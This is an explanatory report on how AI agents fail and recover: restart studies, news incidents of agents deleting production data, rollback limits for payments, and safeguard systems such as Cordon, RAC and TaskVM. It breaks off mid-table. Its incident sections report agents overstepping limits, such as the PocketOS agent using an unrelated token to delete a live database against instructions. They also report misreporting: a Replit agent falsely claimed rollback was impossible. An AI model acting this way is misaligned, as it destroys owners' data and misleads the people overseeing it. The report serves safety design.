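A log records only one attempt by one policy, which is too little to show that a state is a dead end. If an agent would succeed from a state six times out of ten, each of its failures can still look like an error that it could not repair.

For example, in one failure from the study by Zhao and colleagues, an agent tried to move into a project's repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, although the problem became visible only at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository. The published account doesn't suggest that the agent had destroyed any files, so even at step 23 it could probably have copied the finished pages into the right folder.

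A better test is to go back to the state and try again. *SecondChance* (2026) does this by saving the state immediately after an error, restoring it and letting a model continue from there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart failed runs from many points along the way. They write V(h) for the probability that the same agent succeeds after a history h, using only the steps it has left. If s is the state that h leads to, including the number of steps left, then:

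V(h) ≤ P*(s)

The best policy does at least as well as the agent's own, so one successful restart shows that the state was not a dead end. Even if every restart fails, a different policy might succeed.

Shen and colleagues restarted 47 failed runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects, 15,576 times in total. Four language models had each read the logs and marked the step where a run first went wrong. For 66 percent of the marks, the agent's estimated chance of success was no lower after the marked step than before it. Some estimates rested on as few as 16 restarts on each side of a step, so they could have missed small drops. Still, a mistake that looks decisive in a log may have barely reduced the agent's chance of success.

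The result applies to tasks that the agent could sometimes solve. Shen and colleagues chose runs from tasks that the agent had completed in two to six of eight attempts. It had failed all eight attempts on 28 of their 150 tasks, and restarts might have looked much worse on those.

They also identify a point of no return in each run. From that point on, enough restarts have failed that the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the chance of success is below 15 percent. With their formula, 16 failures and no successes give a limit of 2.71/(16 + 2.71), or 14.5 percent. The point is useful for deciding when to give up on a run, but it is a weaker finding than a dead end because it applies only to that agent with its remaining steps and does not rule out a small chance of success.

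Agents may also fail to recover because they do not try. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put agents that operate a computer into erroneous states and tested whether they could return to an earlier, intact state. Agents that carried on with their task rarely returned to one. With an explicit procedure that specified which state to restore, agents recovered more than ten times as often. Someone judging these agents only from logs of the unprompted runs would have greatly underestimated what they could repair.

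Observed recovery is still the right measure for predicting how an unattended agent will behave, because an owner gains little from a repair that the agent could make but never does. An accurate label would be "did not recover", together with the model, the tools and the number of steps allowed. "Unrecoverable" is a stronger claim and needs evidence about what other policies could do.

### When a restore repeats the fault

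Restoring files does not change the policy that damaged them. Some runs in the study by Wang and colleagues went wrong because a manager agent garbled the question it passed to its team. Restoring the team to the moment it received the question would leave it with the same garbled version.

The agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but never fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

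The value of a restore therefore depends on how likely the agent is to repeat its fault. Suppose it does so with probability q after each restore, independently of earlier attempts, and succeeds whenever it avoids the fault. Its chance of succeeding within n restores is:

1 − qⁿ

With five restores, the chance of success is more than 99 percent if q is 0.3, but only 41 percent if q is 0.9. If q is 1, no number of restores helps. In the earlier example of the fast and careful actions, restoring and trying again worked well because the fast action failed only one time in ten. If it had failed every time because of a mistaken belief, the agent would have kept restoring and failing for as long as it chose that action.

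There is evidence that q is often below 1, even when the agent stays the same. Bang and colleagues restarted a computer-using agent from different points in its failed runs. For the same number of attempts, resuming partway through worked better than starting over, especially when the agent had few attempts. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in written reasoning. In more than 20 percent of failed attempts, another continuation from just before the error reached the correct answer.

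Random variation in a model's output can therefore be enough to avoid a mistake the second time. This makes it less certain that a restore would repeat the fault in all 56 runs. An agent that wrote a bad plan might write a better one after a restore, and only rerunning it would show how often. But a garbled brief stays garbled however often the agent tries.

Even in those 56 runs, where a restore was found not to be enough, a better policy might have recovered by checking the belief, dropping the plan or asking for the original question.

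A restore also has to happen at the right time. Shen and colleagues compared rules for when to abandon a run and start again. Restarting when their measurements showed that a fresh start was worth more than continuing raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step that a language model had marked as the first mistake slightly reduced success.

Saving a checkpoint does not detect errors. When Wang and colleagues counted only controls that would have both detected the fault and reached the affected state, checkpoints qualified in one run. Yet in 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and agents acted on it in only seven of those. If a system restores an earlier state and also shows the agent this evidence, the agent has a reason to choose differently.

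## Deleted data: five incidents and who was able to repair them

The failed runs in these studies mostly took place in test environments, where an agent had little of value to destroy. Between July 2025 and November 2026, five deletions of real data made the news. AI agents caused four of them. The fifth was also blamed on an agent at first, but the broadcaster involved found that a person had made the mistake. Nobody reported that an agent had recovered the data in any of the five cases.

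### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing the agent on Replit's platform. According to Fortune, the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing in the running system was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data himself and suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. Fortune does not give a recovery time or mention any records that stayed lost. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was improving its rollback systems.

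### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club's online course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The organization's founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the loss of that data in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under his newsletter name, alexeyondata.

On 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a list of them in a "state file". Grigorev had put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent advised against it. He had also left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create duplicates.

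Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to his new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then ran `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that this was simpler than removing the duplicates one by one. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

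When Grigorev asked where the database was, the agent correctly answered that it was gone. The automatic snapshots were gone too. AWS's event log listed a backup from 2 a.m. that day, but he could not open it. He upgraded his support plan, which added about 10 percent to his cloud bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot he could not see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, recovering 1,943,200 rows in one table alone. Grigorev reports no missing data, but he went a day without the platform and was left with a higher bill.

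### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post on X, that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for managing domain names but that also allowed its holder to delete live data. A single request removed the live database and the backups stored with it, which Crane says took nine seconds.

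Crane wrote in a post on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives the date as 24 April.

When asked to explain itself, the agent called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Crane wrote that his newest recoverable backup was three months old, and that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

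In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reports that the customer got back "all their data". Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab also says the agent's request had made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

The reported delays of 30 minutes and 30 hours measure different periods. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes, counted from when the two men made contact. Crane's 30 hours ran from the deletion to his post. Neither figure covers the whole delay. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, in a message that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database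 gets their data* (2026) dates to 27 April, so PocketOS was without its current data for about two days.

It is less clear when Cooper learned of the problem. Crane later said that Cooper acted "the moment he found out", but Crane's original post describes alerting Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes a reply.

The recovery came too late for Saturday's customers, who arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane had switched to the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

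### A television series, October 2026

*TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 14 October 2026) summarised a report in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* about the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Unnamed sources said that the production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season, with no way to restore it. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical failure.

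*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, no AI was involved and a backup had failed. TV4 was examining a problem with its own programme, but a named executive's account of an investigation is still better evidence than anonymous claims.

Nobody has recovered the original edit of TV4's reality show, but the raw footage survived. Editors have to cut every episode again, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), and TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

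### A law professor's notes, November 2026

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. It deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, as Tom's Hardware reported on 6 November in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Claude wrote that it had deleted the files through carelessness.

By then the files had been recovered through the online storage service Dropbox. Dropbox lets users restore deleted files, so Baude probably recovered them himself.

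### Who could repair the damage

The table groups the incidents by who was able to restore the deleted data. It splits "recoverable with people" into recovery by the user and recovery by the provider's staff, because a user can often act at once, while help from the provider has to wait until its staff respond.

| Incident | What disappeared | Recoverable | When it came back | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
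| Replit | Live database | With the user | By 23 July 2025 | No data, as far as reported |
| DataTalks.Club | Live database, snapshots, servers | With the provider's staff | After about 24 hours | A day of service |
| PocketOS | Live database and its backups | With the provider's staff | After about two days | Two days of normal service |
| Television series | Finished edit | By nobody | Never | The edit and the November premiere |
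| Law professor | Syllabus and lecture notes | With the user, probably | By 6 November 2026 | No data, as far as reported |

No incident falls under "recoverable alone" or "recoverable with tools", but parts of the damage might. While Grigorev waited for AWS, he rebuilt the servers and the network fairly quickly with Terraform, and the agent could probably have done the same. He needed AWS only for the data. The law professor's files would count as recoverable with tools if the agent could have used Dropbox.

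The label for the television series depends on the goal. If the goal was to recover the original edit, the loss is permanent. If it was to broadcast the season eventually, the state was recoverable with people, since editors could start again from the raw footage. If it was to broadcast on 22 November, the state was probably a dead end.

These five incidents cannot show how often each kind of repair works, because they all made the news, and a deletion that someone reverses in a minute rarely does.

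### The same request, different outcomes

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer made the same kind of deletion request by hand. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer explains that two volumes were in conflict and that they deleted the one holding the live data. They asked whether Railway could restore it, even from a backup in its own infrastructure.

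A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer would have had 48 hours to cancel it if they had deleted the volume through Railway's website, but requests sent directly by a program bypassed that delay. There is no record in the thread of the data being recovered.

Railway restored PocketOS's data after the same request. If it kept disaster backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab's account implies, it may have had a copy of the other customer's volume too, though a technical reason may have prevented it from using that copy. Attention may also explain the different outcomes. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while the earlier customer's thread received one reply from a member of staff.

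Whether a deleted Railway volume counted as recoverable in April 2026 therefore depended on how the request arrived, what copies Railway held and whether someone there looked for them. An agent controlled only the first of these. The PocketOS agent admitted that it had not read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume. The documentation described the deletion as permanent, which was true for anyone outside Railway.

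The agent's decision to delete a volume without checking what was on it was equally careless whether or not Railway had a copy in another building, though the copy affects how much harm the decision did. Someone who grades agents by how many of their errors are permanent is therefore also grading the backup arrangements of the companies that use those agents.

### Reports of loss that were wrong

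Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback. If he had believed it, he might have abandoned data he could still recover, and the false report would have had the same effect as a real loss. He told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known what he had since learned.

An agent can also report damage that never happened. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (May 2026) wrote that Railway's own agent had reported erasing a volume and creating a new one. Railway's support bot looked at the user's screenshots and replied that both changes were marked "Discarded", so the agent had never applied them. Destructive changes prepared by Railway's agent take effect only after the user reviews and approves them.

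Such mistakes happen because an agent can report only on what it can see, while whether a state is recoverable depends on everything in it, including copies at another site. The PocketOS agent could see that it had deleted a volume but not that Railway had disaster backups. When an agent reports that data is gone for good, it usually knows at most that it has found no way to get the data back.

People make the same mistake. Grigorev found no snapshots in his AWS account and had to consider that the data might be gone. He had reason to keep asking because an entry in the event log showed that a backup had existed less than a day earlier.

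Looking for a surviving copy is worthwhile even if most reports of permanent loss are true. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten are true and that each search takes an hour. Ten hours of searching would then recover one set of data on average, so searching saves time whenever the data would take more than ten hours to recreate. Two and a half years of coursework, which nobody could recreate, would justify a far longer search.

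### Deleting the backups as well

Deleting a database is a smaller mistake if a good backup remains. Users may see the same outage with or without a backup, but the two cases are different states in a model that records which snapshots exist. An action that deletes both the data and the backup also makes it impossible to repair the loss by restoring that backup.

The difference in risk can be large. Suppose an agent deletes a live database by mistake in one task out of 1,000, and the backup is unusable 1 percent of the time. If the two failures are independent, the owner loses everything in one task out of 100,000. If the command that deletes the database always deletes the backup too, the owner loses everything in one task out of 1,000, however reliable the backup was beforehand.

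PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were both in the second position without knowing it. Crane complains that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. At DataTalks.Club, the deletion instruction to AWS covered the snapshots as well as the database. Each company got its data back only because its provider held another copy that the agent's command had not destroyed. The case of the television series seems different, since TV4 describes a mistaken deletion and a backup failure without linking them.

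Grigorev has since made backups that Terraform does not manage, so `terraform destroy` does not delete them. He also turned on deletion protection, though he notes that someone can still disable it with a command. Every night, an automatic process builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. It then stops the database and keeps it until the next night's copy is ready. This test would reveal silent backup failures that a list of snapshots would not show.

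He has also taken away the agent's access. Claude Code now writes the plan, and he reviews it and runs the commands himself. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he discusses why limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. The PocketOS deletion supports this view. The agent ignored instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but a token that worked only for domain names would have prevented the deletion.

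### Delayed deletion

Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway began keeping volumes deleted by a program for another 48 hours, as it already did for volumes that users deleted on its website (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). Railway also delays deleting the backups.

In a formal model, this is a change to the environment. The agent can still send the same request, but the request leads to a different state:

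- Before the change, it took the volume from "live" to "deleted" immediately.
- After the change, it takes the volume from "live" to "awaiting deletion, 48 hours left". The volume becomes "deleted" only if nobody restores it before the time runs out.

For a customer with no other copy and no help from Railway's staff, the first version led immediately to an unrecoverable state. The second leads to a recoverable one, even if the agent is just as careless and doesn't know about the delay. The shelf that researchers put below the edge of a robot's table worked the same way, by catching objects that the robot still knocked off.

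Railway's staff could restore PocketOS's volume under the old rule, so the state was already recoverable if the action set includes their help. The change moved the power to repair it from the staff to the customer. Agents may have gained some of that power too, since Abdelwahab writes that instant undo is now available through the API. If an agent can call it, the state would be recoverable with tools.

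The model's state has to include the hours remaining, because the same deleted volume is recoverable in hour 47 and may be lost for good in hour 49. Recovery then depends on how soon someone notices. With a 10 percent chance of noticing in each hour, the chance that someone notices in time is over 99 percent. At 1 percent per hour, it is 38 percent. The delay therefore protects a busy booking system much better than a rarely opened archive. Crane noticed his loss within minutes, but if he had gone home that Friday afternoon and next looked on Monday morning, a 48-hour delay would have expired.

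The protection also covers only deleted volumes, so it does not help if an agent empties a database's tables but leaves the volume in place.

Even within the 48 hours, the customer has to know how to recover the data. In the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway user tried to reach the data on a deleted volume by reattaching the volume to a service. The attempt failed, and the user reported losing development data. Railway's support bot explained that the data still exists during the 48 hours, but the usual commands do not work on the volume.

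## Payments, messages and other effects that a rollback does not reach

A surviving copy can replace a deleted database, because a copy of data is as good as the original. But once an agent has sent a payment or an email, the effect is in a bank's ledger or a stranger's inbox, where restoring a snapshot of the agent's own system can't change it. Restoring the system can even do harm by erasing the agent's record of what it has already done.

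### An invoice paid twice

To see how this happens, write the state as a pair, s = (x, y). The inside part x is everything a snapshot covers, such as files and the agent's conversation. The outside part y is everything else that matters to the task, such as bank balances and what people have read. If the snapshot saved x₀, a rollback has this effect:

(x, y) → (x₀, y)

Suppose an agent must pay a $400 invoice exactly once. It pays and then crashes. The system automatically restores a snapshot from just before the payment, in which the invoice is still marked unpaid, so the agent pays again.

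| Moment | Inside: the agent's record | Outside: what the supplier has received |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Unpaid | $0 |
| After the payment | Paid | $400 |
| After the restore | Unpaid | $400 |
| After the second payment | Paid | $800 |

The job had finished just before the crash. The restore then created a state that had never existed before, in which the money was gone and there was no record of it.

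This state is not a dead end, because the agent could still check the bank's transactions, but nothing in its own records gives it a reason to. The inside part is the same after the restore as it was at the snapshot, so a policy that depends only on that part must do the same thing in both states. If it pays at the snapshot, it will pay again after the restore, and the only way it can avoid this is by never paying at all. To get both cases right, the agent needs information from outside or a record that the rollback doesn't change.

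The rule that an extra action cannot lower the best chance of success does not apply here, because the system restored the snapshot automatically and the agent had no choice.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence*, using Claude Code with an open language model and simulated services. In all ten runs with a restore, and in none of the ten without one, the agent repeated an action that had already taken effect. The usual protection is a reference number. If a bank receives the same number twice, it ignores the second request. An ordinary program sends an identical request when it retries, but a language model may write a new reference number, and the bank then processes the retry as a new payment.

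Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensured that each action took effect exactly once. One remedy is to have ordinary program code create the reference before the snapshot and attach it to the invoice, so that the restored agent uses the same reference.

### The output commit problem

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides the methods for restarting failed computers into two groups. Checkpoint-based methods rely only on saved states, while log-based methods also record events between saves. Both can return a group of computers to a consistent state, but neither can undo the printing of a page or recover banknotes that a cash machine has dispensed.

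The output commit problem is how a system can send output to the outside world without later rolling back to a state in which that output was never sent. The standard solution is to make sure that the system can always recover the state from which it sends the output before releasing it. This delays every output, though logging can shorten the delay because a log entry is usually quicker to write than a full checkpoint.

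For the invoice, the system would save the record "about to pay, reference 7315" before contacting the bank. After a crash, it would return to that record, not to an earlier one. This leaves a small gap, because if the system crashes after the save but before the bank's confirmation, the record does not show whether the payment went through. The system could then pay twice if it sends the payment again, or never pay if it doesn't.

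Closing this gap requires the bank's help, however often the agent saves its state. The bank must either ignore requests that repeat a payment reference or answer questions about past payments. Whether the same crash is harmless or expensive can therefore depend on the bank.

### Sagas and compensating steps

Databases usually protect a group of changes by keeping them all provisional until the last one succeeds. This works badly for long jobs, because other users may have to wait for the data. In a 1987 paper called *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that each take effect immediately. Each step except the last has a compensating step, C₁, C₂ and so on, which offsets it. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

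T₁ T₂ … Tₙ, or T₁ … Tⱼ Cⱼ … C₁ for some j smaller than n

Either the whole job finishes, or the system compensates for every completed step in reverse order. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then can't find a rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

A compensating step offsets an earlier action rather than restoring the old state. Suppose a flight had 80 bookings before the agent added one, and 5 other people have booked since. Cancelling the agent's booking should leave 85. Restoring the saved figure of 80 would erase the other customers' bookings. Compensation therefore suits shared data better than a snapshot does, but it also lets other people see and act on a step before the system offsets it.

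The order of the steps matters when some are hard to offset. Suppose a flight costs $400 with no refund, a hotel allows free cancellation, and the hotel is full one time in ten. An agent that buys the flight first loses $40 on average to unusable tickets. If it books the hotel first, it loses nothing, because it can cancel the hotel if it fails to get the flight. Both orders use the same actions, but only buying the flight first can lead to a loss that the agent cannot repair.

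### An email server that could rewind

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a tool that combined rollback with compensation in a working email server. The tool was for operators, who run such servers and sometimes misconfigure them. If an operator finds that a faulty filter has been damaging mail for a week, restoring last week's backup would also lose a week of good mail.

The server avoids this by logging what users do before their actions reach the mail system. *Undo for Operators* calls the log a record of user intent. When something goes wrong, the operator rewinds all the stored data, repairs the fault and replays the logged actions on the repaired system. Brown and Patterson report that this slowed the server only slightly and that one disk could hold days or weeks of the log. The log has to survive the rewind, which the record of the $400 payment did not do.

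Here, the outside part of the state includes what users have already read. Suppose the operator's repair adds a virus filter, and the replay then removes a message that someone read and answered on Tuesday. That person still remembers the message. Brown and Patterson describe the replay as tracking such visible inconsistencies and "compensating" for them. In this case, compensation can hardly be more than an explanation, such as a note in the inbox about why the message is gone. The mailbox is then correct, but the reply sent on Tuesday is still in someone else's inbox.

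### How often agent research includes rollback

Rollback of any kind is uncommon in research on agents that carry information from one task to the next. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on this subject and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it required.

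The figure of 27 is rough. When two coders labelled a sample separately, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as including rollback. The 435 works also include benchmarks, surveys and older papers on human memory, which had little reason to offer a rollback. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably did not miss a large body of it.

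The count also combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished job, and undoing an effect in the outside world. The invoice requires the last of these, which Ding and colleagues note is rarer than the total suggests.

### Holding effects back until a check passes

The surest way to avoid undoing a payment is not to send it too early. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. Changes to files go into a temporary copy of the workspace, which the agent can read as if they were real. Emails, payments and other external effects wait in an "effect outbox". For a task T, the commit rule is:

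commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cₜ stands for the limits in force at time t: what the user currently wants, what the agent is authorized to do, and the system's policy. E is the set of external effects, and W and D are the agent's writes and deletions. Cordon may commit a task only if the task passes the check, its external effects are still pending, and its file changes can still be reversed. If the check fails, Cordon discards the file changes and cancels the effects.

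Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating a failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but the message may leak the key. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so it can trace the message to the logs before anyone receives it.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent broke the rules in all 45. Protections modelled on existing tools stopped 14 violations in time, detected 5 too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks were built around five kinds of risk that Cordon is designed to catch, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism works than that agents often need it. When a person approved every task, the average time rose from about 26 to 31 seconds, including the wait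 for approval.

If a crash interrupts release, Cordon keeps any effect that was still waiting in the outbox. It resends an effect it had already sent only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it marks the effect for review or compensation. With the invoice, this avoids a second payment but may leave the supplier unpaid until someone looks into it. For payments, that is usually the better mistake, because a supplier is more likely to report a missing payment than an extra one.

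These guarantees cover only the actions that pass through Cordon, so they exclude any plugin with effects that Cordon cannot observe. If later steps depend on a reply from outside, any system also has to release some effects before the task is finished. An agent cannot read the answer to an email that is still in the outbox, and it cannot find out whether an airline will accept a booking without trying to book.

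### Recording how to offset each action

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) lets actions take effect immediately and prepares to offset them, much as a saga does. RAC logs every action an agent takes through a tool and pairs it with one that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". It also needs to pass the right details to the reversing action, such as the booking reference. The developer or the maker of the tool can supply the pairs. If neither has, RAC uses a language model to work them out.

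When an action fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for all the agent's logged actions in reverse order and sends the agent a report of what happened. Program code controls this process but uses a language model for some decisions. The agent keeps its memory of the failure, which it would lose if a system restored it to an earlier point in the conversation.

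The experiments compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole job and its compensations in advance. On existing customer-service tests, RAC succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of cases, about the same as SagaLLM. These tests also count a case as a success if the agent hands the job to a person and leaves no side effects. In the telecom tests, SagaLLM scored 100 percent but completed 2 percent of the tasks, while RAC scored 99 percent and completed 99 percent of them.

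Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. The table shows how many of three runs succeeded for Gemini 2.5 Flash (before the slash) and the more capable GPT-5.4 (after it).

| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down temporarily | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
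| The same with permanent breakdowns | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Book flights for three people when the third booking always fails | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

The flight task is the most direct test of compensation, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. RAC did better than the others with the weaker model but failed every run with the stronger one, a failure Perera and colleagues attribute to hallucination. With the weaker model, it also averaged 15 compensations per run when two would have been enough. The agent had probably booked and cancelled the same seats several times, which a real airline might have charged for. Three runs per task are too few for firm conclusions, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it.

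RAC's most doubtful assumption is that an action with no known opposite has no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of printing. There is no "unprint" command, and a system that raised an error over every such action would get in the way of ordinary work. But the same rule would class a payment as free of side effects if nobody had supplied a refund command. RAC could then report a complete rollback with the supplier's $400 still missing. Perera and colleagues suggest letting the user decide about such actions, or having a language model judge whether they have side effects.

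### Showing users what cannot be undone

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, make this distinction visible to the user. Their system, TaskVM, works with agents that operate applications by clicking and typing, and it sorts actions into three classes:

- **Reversible:** the agent can undo the action completely, as when it clears a draft.
- **Compensatable:** the effect persists, but another action can offset it, as when the agent sends a cancellation after a mistaken notice.
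- **Irreversible:** nothing can restore the earlier situation, as when the agent deletes an account's archives or completes a financial settlement.

Before a rollback, TaskVM shows which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot offset automatically. The user therefore learns, before relying on the undo button, that it will not reverse a payment.

The boundary between the last two classes depends on other people. TaskVM treats a completed payment as irreversible, although a refund is a standard example of compensation. Both labels can be right, depending on who has to return the money. A shop's agent that charges a customer by mistake can issue a refund with a command, so the mistake is recoverable with tools. An agent that pays the wrong supplier has to ask for the money back, so its mistake is recoverable only with people, and only if the supplier agrees.

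In automated tests, TaskVM restored protected information in four of six trials. Two comparison agents restored none in eight trials because neither had a restore command. In a study with 37 people, 11 participants used TaskVM's rollback a total of 17 times, while 2 used the rollback in a chat interface a total of 4 times. Participants rated their control over recovery higher with TaskVM (5.56 out of 7, compared with 4.63).

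The study replayed the same recorded agent runs in both interfaces, so these ratings do not show that TaskVM repairs more. Participants also trusted the agent more with TaskVM, even though the agent behaved the same way in both. The results are good evidence that people use an undo when they can see what it covers.

### Does a refund count as recovery?

Researchers have no agreed test for when a compensation is good enough, partly because the answer depends on the goal. Colombo and Pace (2013), in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, found no standard theory and compared several definitions of correctness.

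Suppose a shop's agent charges a customer $400 by mistake on Monday. The customer has $500 in the bank and owes $300 in rent on Tuesday. The charge leaves $100, so the rent payment fails and the bank adds a $25 fee. On Thursday the agent refunds the $400. The account now holds $475, and the landlord knows the rent is late.

The table shows how three goals classify the state just after the mistaken charge, assuming that the agent can issue refunds.

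| Goal | State just after the charge |
|---|---|
| The customer ends the week no poorer | Recoverable with tools, if the refund also covers any fee |
| The rent goes out on Tuesday | Recoverable with tools, but only if the refund arrives in time |
| The shop never charges a customer by mistake | Dead end |

Only the last goal forbids a mistaken charge along the way, whatever the final balance is. The state therefore needs a marker that records the mistaken charge and that no action can clear, as with the published measurements in the coding example. A modeller who leaves the marker out will describe the same refund as a full recovery.

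The agent systems suit different goals. RAC is designed to leave no unintended effects behind, which is a goal about the final state. TaskVM's formula is similar, because it compares protected information with what the applications currently display. A protected record that the agent changes and then changes back would therefore pass. Cordon's outbox can also enforce a rule about what must never happen, because it stops a forbidden message before anyone sees it, but only if the check recognises the message as forbidden.

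Under an absolute rule, every state after the mistaken charge is a dead end, so a planner scored only on reaching the goal gains nothing by issuing the refund. A finite penalty avoids this. If the penalty is 50 for each mistaken charge plus 1 for each dollar not returned, the total for a $400 charge is 450 if the planner keeps the money and 50 if it refunds it. The planner then has a reason to avoid the mistake and, if it makes one, to give the money back.

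## Driverless cars: autonomy levels defined by who handles a failure

If a car's software fails at 60 miles an hour, restoring a snapshot cannot help, because someone or something has to stop the car within seconds. The car industry's standard definitions of driving automation depend on who or what does this.

### Who takes over at each level

Companies and regulators describe driving automation with six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels come from the engineering standard J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021 edition).

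The levels depend on who drives and who performs the "fallback". Driving means steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to it, but not choosing the destination. The fallback is the response when a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, or when the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for, such as a particular area or type of weather.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who performs the fallback |
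|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A person, with varying amounts of help | The person |
| 3 | The system, in limited conditions | A person who must be ready to take over |
| 4 | The system, in limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

At level 3, the person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road but must respond to the system's prompts. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) calls this person the "fallback-ready user" in its rules for cars in public use. After a failure, the user decides whether and how to stop the car, according to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

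At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. Some level 3 cars can also perform part of the fallback, and ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the 2021 edition made this clearer. The levels therefore differ in whether the design relies on a person, so a level 3 car that happens to stop by itself is still at level 3.

### Stopping safely and finishing the trip

The fallback at level 4 ends in a "minimal risk condition". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's 2026 rules for testing, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car stopped at the side of the road is a typical example.

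A car that has pulled over is safe, but it has not finished its trip. Reaching a minimal risk condition is safety recovery, and finishing the trip is task recovery. A level 4 car must be able to achieve safety recovery without help, but level 4 does not specify whether it can also finish the trip without help. These invented examples all involve a level 4 car.

| What happens | Stopping safely | Finishing the trip |
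|---|---|---|
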